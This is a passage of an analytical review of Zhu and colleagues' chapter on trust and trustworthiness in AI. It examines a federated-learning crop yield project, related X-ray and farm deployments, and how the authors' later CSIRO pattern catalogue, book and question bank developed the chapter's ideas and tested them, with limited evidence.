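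Privacy is the clearest example of how the farmers came to trust the system. The team kept the raw data local and encrypted the model updates, but found both federated learning and the security measures hard to explain. Farmers accepted the arrangement because they already trusted the team and could grasp that their data never left the local server and that the encryption was strong. They had very little trust in any third party that might use the data, even for a good cause. In the chapter's terms, their estimate of the system depended mostly on their estimate of the people running it. They would probably have trusted a badly built version just as much if the same people had offered it.

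For transparency, the team opened its code, data and models to stakeholders as far as confidentiality allowed, although the farmers couldn't evaluate them directly. It kept a registry of contributing farmers and their paddocks, and another that linked each farmer's local models to the matching global model. A decentralised aggregator replaced the central server, so training no longer depended on a single machine. Zhu and colleagues write that these features increased trust among the participants. Lo and colleagues had pointed out that a registry can itself be a privacy risk, since records of when a device connects may reveal its owner's habits, but Zhu and colleagues don't mention this.

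Farmers could withdraw at any time and have their data deleted, but the team didn't immediately update the model to remove what it had learned from that data. Federated learning protected farmers' privacy during training, but it also makes this removal harder. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira et al., 2025) explains that retraining from scratch removes a participant's influence most completely, but takes a lot of computation and needs the other participants to be available again. Faster methods may leave some of that influence in the model, partly because the coordinator never had the raw data and has to work from indirect signals such as model updates, as *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes. The participant who leaves has no reliable way to check the result.

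Withdrawal is also a weak form of contestability. The chapter mentions no way for a farmer to dispute a forecast, and farmers who used the model could only decline to rely on it.

Accountability depended largely on the legal agreement between the farmers and the team. Nobody had assigned it to particular roles, although Zhu and colleagues argue elsewhere in the chapter that AI projects should assign it this way. The records of data, code and models would at least have let an investigator trace a fault.

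### What one project can show

The project shows that a team can attend to most of the principles and still miss things that a checklist reveals, such as the unexplained fairness work. It can't show that the framework improves a system, because Zhu and colleagues applied the framework only afterwards. Their claim that a registry increased trust is only an impression from their own experience, since they didn't measure anyone's trust and had no comparison project.

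Weak evidence of this kind is common in the field. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies, of which 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. It excluded case studies that, like this one, didn't use empirical methods with human participants.

Other research makes the farmers' reliance on the team plausible. *Scale, trust, and the digital divide* (Bhattarai, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of AI in agriculture and classified 66% of them as showing low trust. It distinguishes trust in how a system performs from trust in how its owners handle data, and the chapter describes only the second kind. A company might find that kind harder to earn. In a US survey cited in *Private Computation Space* (Lei, Abid and colleagues, 2026), 69% of farmers had privacy concerns about sharing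 their data and 73% didn't trust private companies.

Researchers can measure such attitudes more directly. *Harnessing discrete choice experiments to elicit preferred configurations* reports an experiment in which crop advisors chose between AI tools with different features. Concerns about trust and usability strongly deterred them from choosing complex tools. A similar experiment could have tested whether the registries or the encryption mattered to the farmers.

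### The 2021 X-ray experiment

*Blockchain-based Trustworthy Federated Learning Architecture* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, August 2021), which shares three authors with the chapter, reports a quantitative test of a related design. The test used chest X-rays instead of crops. The researchers divided 21,220 images from two public collections equally between a test set and three simulated clients, which stood in for hospitals. The task was to classify each image as normal, COVID-19, lung opacity or pneumonia.

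For accountability, the architecture recorded hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the models on a blockchain, a shared record that participants can't easily alter. The models were too large for the blockchain, so they stayed in ordinary databases. For fairness, the clients sampled rare conditions more often during training. Each class was weighted by the total number of test images divided by the number in that class, about 2.1 for normal X-rays and 16.4 for pneumonia.

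Twelve experiments compared training with and without this sampling in six pairs. Test accuracy was higher with the sampling in five pairs, by 0.08 to 11.48 percentage points, and lower by 2.29 points in the other. Results also varied widely between apparently identical runs. One of the two models scored 82.34%, 81.55% and 64.28% when trained without the sampling. The largest gain came from the pair that included the unusually low 64.28% score, so it may be weak evidence of the sampling's effect.

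"Fairness" here meant balance between diseases, not fair treatment of groups of people. The researchers had also mixed the images randomly, so the three clients had almost the same proportions of each disease. The experiment therefore hardly tested the differences between clients that make federated learning difficult.

The blockchain was fast enough, averaging 2.3 seconds for a single upload and about 4 milliseconds for a retrieval over 100 runs. When the three clients uploaded one after another, the longest delay was 16.5 seconds. The experiment didn't include an audit. An auditor could detect a change to a recorded model, but couldn't tell whether a hospital had used genuine X-rays, because the record of each dataset was a hash of only its size and a timestamp. Verifying the data was one of the problems that motivated the design.

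### A 2026 deployment on farms

Lei and colleagues, most of them at Cornell University, ran federated learning in two agricultural settings for much longer. In New York, three research sites used it for six months in a system for monitoring soil nitrogen. The sites grew plants engineered to change leaf colour when nitrogen is low, and the shared model learned to pick out the plants in photographs. For ten months in California, clients used data from ten public weather stations to predict the next day's evapotranspiration, the water lost from soil and plants.

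The project team found that federated learning alone wasn't enough for privacy. It keeps raw data on the farm, but the cloud provider might inspect the updates, and someone with the finished model might work out whether a particular record was in the training data. So the team combined the updates inside secure hardware and added noise using differential privacy. The crop farmers had been reassured that their data never left the local server. This was true, but information could still leak through the model. Zhu and colleagues mention "strong privacy guarantees" but don't specify them.

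The accuracy measures in the table have a maximum of 1, which means a perfect result. The New York measure is the overlap between the predicted and true outlines of the plants, and the California measure is the share of variation that the model explained.

| Training method | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| All data pooled | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Federated | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Federated, with noise | 0.71 | 0.84 |
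| Best single site alone | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Worst single site alone | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Keeping the data local hardly reduced accuracy, but adding noise reduced it much more, especially in New York. With noise, the shared model was still far better than the worst single-site model, but slightly worse than the best one. A farm with very good data might therefore gain no accuracy by joining, and the project would have to offer it another reason to take part.

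The privacy guarantee this noise provided was also fairly weak. Differential privacy has a setting, ε, that limits how much one record can change the probability of any result to a factor of e^ε, apart from a very small allowance for failure. Lei and colleagues used an ε of about 10, which gives a factor of roughly 22,000. Values from 1 to 10 are common in practice, and a smaller value would have strengthened the guarantee but required more noise.

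In the California deployment, one station had no actual evapotranspiration measurements for seven months, and its live accuracy score was 0.66, compared with 0.84 to 0.92 at the other nine. Without measurements, nobody can tell whether a model is getting worse. A yield model has a similar problem every year, because the true yield isn't known until harvest.

Lei and colleagues say farmers can trust their system, but they didn't measure farmers' trust either. They used research sites and public weather data, so no commercial farmer had to decide whether to let the system learn from private records.

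## What the authors kept and dropped in the later pattern catalogue and book

Zhu and colleagues listed many safeguards and illustrated them with one project. Over the next few years, four of the five authors, usually led by Lu, developed the safeguards into a catalogue of reusable patterns. Governatori wasn't a co-author of the catalogue, the book or the studies that led to them.

### Interviews with 21 scientists and engineers

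The groundwork began before the chapter's preprint appeared. For *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021), Lu, Zhu and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at one national science agency from February to April 2021. Ten worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five on land and water. More than half led a team or a group. The researchers recruited them by email or through colleagues' recommendations, and stopped when further interviews added nothing new. Interviewees received a summary of Australia's eight principles beforehand, and the median interview lasted about 37 minutes.

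Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy and security in 17. Accountability came up in 13, wellbeing in 11, fairness in 10, contestability in eight, and human-centred values in only three. These counts measure what people talked about, which isn't necessarily what they cared about. Still, everyone had just read a list that included human-centred values, yet 18 of the people interviewed said nothing that the researchers classed under that heading.

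The main finding was that teams assessed ethical risks once and then forgot about them. One interviewee described a lengthy privacy assessment that led to real controls, but Lu and colleagues point out that a single assessment isn't enough for a system that keeps learning. Another interviewee doubted how well anyone can predict the ways a system might fail. These findings support the chapter's emphasis on monitoring after release. Not all interviewees shared the chapter's principles. One thought explainability was needed only until people know that the system works most of the time.

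Lu and colleagues also report that people often confuse trust with trustworthiness, and they cite the chapter for the difference. The quotations they give don't show this confusion. Interviewees said that users want to be able to trust information, that data providers share more when they trust a project, and that people need evidence before they trust a system. The finding seems to come more from the chapter than from the interviews.

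Most interviewees worked on research projects and concentrated on building models. Lu and colleagues think the results apply to most AI development teams, which seems optimistic because a researcher may never have to run the finished system or answer a customer's complaint about it.

### A template built on the chapter's two distinctions

Lu and colleagues based their template for describing patterns on the interviews, the literature and existing engineering practice. The chapter's two main distinctions became the first two labels in each entry, which classify the pattern as product or process and give its objective as trust or trustworthiness. The rest of the template covers who would use the pattern, whom it affects, when it applies, how relevant it is to each principle, its benefits and drawbacks, and its "known uses", meaning existing examples.

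The trust label was hard to apply. The 2021 list gives trust as the objective of the AI mode switcher, a pattern that lets a user turn the AI part of a system on or off. Four months later, in *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2022), Lu, Zhu and colleagues listed the same benefits but gave the objective as trustworthiness. Both labels make sense, since an off switch can stop a system that is misbehaving and can also reassure people who never use it. But each entry has only one label, so it doesn't show that the pattern serves both objectives.

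### Governance becomes a separate category

The roadmap reviews 159 studies. It keeps the chapter's division between principles that resemble software qualities and principles that concern governance, often in nearly the same words, but applies it to seven principles from a Harvard mapping study instead of Australia's eight.

The larger change is that governance gets its own section. The chapter listed ethics boards and licensed developers among the process safeguards, and put regulation and training in a separate list of work for industry and society. The roadmap arranges all of this by industry, organisation and team, following the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. This shows who has the power to take each measure, which is an improvement because a developer can write a fairness test but can't set up a regulator.

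The idea of "role-level accountability" changed meaning between the chapter and the roadmap. Lu and colleagues cite the chapter for this idea, which means assigning responsibility to particular roles, and give the example of a legal agreement between users, data contributors and the project team. The crop yield project had such an agreement, but Zhu and colleagues had reported that the project did not establish role-level accountability. In the roadmap, Lu and colleagues therefore present as good practice an arrangement that Zhu and colleagues had found incomplete.

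For *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2023), Lu, Zhu and colleagues then ran a much wider search, up to 31 July 2022. They reviewed 205 academic items and 69 items from companies, governments and other practitioners. They excluded anything that discussed only high-level principles or only algorithms, so their search covered the gap the chapter had described between the two. They sorted the results into governance, process and product patterns.

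Lu and colleagues cite the chapter for five patterns: independent oversight, role-level accountability contracts, ethics training, verifiable ethical requirements and continuous deployment. Elsewhere, shared wording and structure suggest a connection but don't prove one. They again call Australia's principles a "close-enough representation" of similar lists. The chapter repeats a phrase about roles, ceremonies and culture under most of its principles, and the catalogue combines these elements in one pattern for adapting agile development. For that pattern, however, they cite a separate study of agile methods, which Whittle co-wrote.

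The catalogue also provides some of the figures missing from the chapter's claim that the field is lopsided. It lists 40 tools and guides from Microsoft, Google, IBM, Meta and Amazon, with the principles each one addresses. Two address contestability, one addresses accountability, and none addresses wellbeing or human-centred values. This count fits the chapter's complaint, but it is weak evidence about the companies' internal processes, because software tools naturally suit principles that engineers can measure.

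Lu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services*, count 63 patterns: 24 for governance, 17 for process and 22 for products. Almost two-thirds are therefore safeguards outside the product, which Zhu and colleagues had asked for in the chapter. The published catalogue doesn't describe seven of the product patterns, such as a "discrimination mitigator" and a "local explainer". All seven concern fairness, privacy or explainability, areas that already had many algorithms.

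### The federated learner

The crop yield project's main technique, federated learning, appears in the catalogue as the "federated learner". The pattern is for the common case where phones and sensors produce huge amounts of data but privacy concerns keep developers from collecting it. The catalogue's example is a group of vehicles that each train a vision model locally.

The roadmap gives the fullest tidy version of the entry:

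| Field | Federated learner |
|---|---|
| Objective | Trustworthiness |
| Target users | Software architects |
| People affected | Employees, management, consumers, regulators |
| Stage | Design |
| Principles served | Privacy; safety and security |
| Applicability | Medium |
| Benefits | Greater privacy and reliability |
| Drawbacks | More development effort, possible sampling bias, a performance penalty |
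| Known uses | TensorFlow Federated, LEAF, FATE |

Zhu and colleagues had already called federated learning "an architectural pattern" in their account of the project. Two other parts of the farm system also have close counterparts in the catalogue. The catalogue recommends decentralised learning for the same reason the project used a decentralised aggregator, and its "co-versioning registry" can link local models to a global one, as the project's registry did.

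Even so, the pattern probably didn't originate in the chapter. In their catalogue entry on the federated learner, Lu and colleagues cite several technical papers, including the collection of federated learning patterns by Lo and colleagues, but not the chapter. Lu, Zhu and Xu also worked on that collection, so the farm project and the catalogue entry may share a source.

The entry leaves out much of what made the farm project instructive. Its list of people affected omits those who contribute data, and the roadmap repeats this list for all eight patterns in its table. The drawbacks don't include how hard it is to remove a farmer's influence from the model after the farmer withdraws. An architect could learn from the entry when to use the technique, but not how to explain it to a farmer. The only objective listed is trustworthiness, although the farmers trusted the system partly because they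 could understand that their data never left the local server.

### How trust lost its place

The published catalogue has no trust label. It describes its patterns by context, problem, solution, benefits, drawbacks, related patterns and known uses. Lu and colleagues include "trustworthy AI" and "trust in AI" among the terms that people use "to mean largely the same thing", so they search for all of them. This is a sensible way to avoid missing papers, but it mixes research on how systems behave with research on what people believe about them. In the earlier chapter, Zhu and colleagues had listed that confusion as the first gap.

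The article on chatbots cites the chapter for the distinction between trust and trustworthiness and keeps both as possible objectives of a pattern. In September 2025, CSIRO still promised a "clear differentiation" of the two in the online version, its *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*. But the collection is no longer organised around the distinction, and the chapter's probability model and most of its rules for presenting evidence have no clear counterpart in the published catalogue.

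The effect appears in a pattern for designing interfaces that explain an AI system. Among the ways to increase people's trust, Lu and colleagues list both telling them about the system's limitations and making the system seem human. Telling people about the limitations should make their estimates of the system more accurate. Making it seem human can raise trust without making the system any better, which is a way to mislead people by the chapter's standard of accuracy.

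The catalogue also classifies people differently. The chapter distinguished six types of truster, partly by what evidence they could understand. The catalogue has ten types of industry-level stakeholder, divided mostly by whether they make, buy, use or regulate AI. The new classification suits governance, since a company that buys a finished system can't demand the same things of its developers as a company that trains its own, but it doesn't help anyone decide which evidence to show a loan applicant.

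The claim that nobody can fully specify an AI system also became less prominent. It is still in the roadmap, but the catalogue has only a weaker claim about greater uncertainty and risk. In the pattern for verifiable requirements, Lu and colleagues advise teams to revise or remove any ethical requirement that nobody can check. The advice in the chapter was to rely more on process when principles are hard to define. The two are compatible if a person can do the checking, for example by confirming that a team consulted the people affected. But a team in a hurry could take the newer advice as permission to delete any requirement it can't measure.

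### The book, the question bank and AI agents

Addison-Wesley published *Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) on 8 December 2023. The book opens with a thought experiment about a robot called Robbie, and six of its twelve chapters present the catalogue. A separate chapter covers techniques for fairness, privacy and explainability. No chapter or section heading is about trust, although the subtitle includes the phrase "trustworthy AI systems".

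The crop yield project has no chapter in the book either. The book's two case studies come from companies. One covers risk-based AI governance at Telstra, a large Australian telecommunications company, and the other covers an independent audit of AI for recruiting and managing staff at Reejig. Both cases are closer than a research project to the commercial pressures that Mittelstadt thought would defeat ethical methods. A third chapter in the same part of the book gives guidelines on diversity and inclusion, which the original chapter covered in one line about the make-up of project teams.

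The vocabulary has since moved from ethics towards risk. In the online catalogue, the "ethics committee" is now a "RAI risk committee" (RAI stands for responsible AI), and the "ethical black box", which records what a system does so that investigators can study accidents, is now a "RAI black box". CSIRO has also mapped the patterns to the EU AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The mapping makes the catalogue more useful to compliance departments, which need to show auditors which requirements they have met.

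A pattern is useful only to a team that knows it has a problem, so in *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024), including Lu, Zhu and Whittle, wrote questions for finding risks. They extracted 382 questions from five frameworks by governments and Microsoft, merged the overlapping ones, and later added questions based on the EU AI Act and the ISO standard. The finished bank has 245 questions, arranged under Australia's eight principles.

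The questions come in three levels of detail. On explainability, an executive might ask whether all users can understand the outcome, a manager whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start, and a developer whether the team tried the simplest model that would work. These levels follow the chapter's idea of fitting material to its audience more closely than the catalogue does, although the audience is now inside the organisation. Accountability has 57 questions and contestability only four. Lee and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions can encourage people to tick boxes, so they want answers supported by evidence.

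The work has also expanded to AI agents, which use a large general-purpose model to plan and carry out tasks. CSIRO lists an *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* from 2025, with Lu, Zhu, Xu and Whittle among its authors. Its subtitle describes a collection of "architectural patterns", which puts it on the product side of the older scheme. The older catalogue's AI mode switcher is also relevant to agents, since it can let a person approve or override a decision and can return the system to its state before the decision. Zhu's proposals of August 2026 for controlling agents also included reversible actions and human approval for critical steps.

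### Evidence that the patterns help

Known uses are the catalogue's most common form of evidence, and they mostly show that something exists. The roadmap lists three for the federated learner pattern. TensorFlow Federated and FATE are software for building federated learning systems, and LEAF is a benchmark for testing them. None shows that adopting the pattern helped a company protect privacy better.

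Some known uses also do less than the pattern requires. The "continuous ethical validator" monitors a running system and sends an alert when the system breaches an ethical requirement. Lu and colleagues want it to check outcomes, such as whether the system delivers its intended benefits. Their examples are commercial products from Amazon, Microsoft and Qualdo, which they describe as tracking measures such as bias, data quality and changes in a model's behaviour. In the roadmap, they had complained that existing monitoring looks at outputs such as accuracy instead of outcomes. The chapter also called for stakeholders to choose the level of impact that triggers validation, whereas the catalogue refers only to "predefined conditions" without specifying who defines them.

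Lu and colleagues acknowledge the missing evidence and end the catalogue with a plan to test its "utility, usability and effectiveness" in industrial projects.

The chatbot article was an early step, and its authors included people from CSIRO, the bank Westpac and the software company Atlassian. They divided the development of a financial chatbot into six stages, from planning to monitoring, listed what could go wrong at each, and matched the risks to patterns. For example, an Indigenous customer might want answers in English and an Indigenous language. At the planning stage, the team would record this as a user story and turn it into a requirement that testers can check. Risk assessment appears at every stage, which addresses the interviewees' habit of doing it only once.

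The exercise shows that someone who knows the catalogue well can find a pattern for most of the risks on a list. The authors conclude that this demonstrates the catalogue's usefulness, but they built the catalogue, drew up the list and did the matching themselves, and they didn't measure whether a chatbot treated customers any better. They also found that the catalogue lacked two patterns, k-fold cross-validation and blind testing. K-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, is a standard way to evaluate models, so its absence suggests that the catalogue was weaker on ordinary testing than on governance.

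In 2023, Lee and colleagues tried their question bank on eight AI projects. For each project, they chose three to five questions per principle, interviewed the team in two rounds, and recorded the risks they found. They then used the bank in a project for investors that involved 28 companies, with five to ten questions for each, and selected 42 questions for more detailed assessments. They changed the bank's structure and wording in response to participants' feedback. These studies could test whether people understand the questions and whether the answers reveal risks. They weren't designed to compare projects that used the bank with projects that didn't, so they couldn't show whether it prevents harm.

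Better evidence exists for some individual patterns. Lei and colleagues measured how much accuracy federated learning lost in their farm deployment, both on its own and with noise added for privacy. Most of the loss from stronger privacy came from the noise. The catalogue's federated learner doesn't include noise, and the chatbot article lists a "random noise data generator" as a separate pattern, apparently for the same purpose. A team that tested the federated learner alone would therefore miss most of that loss.
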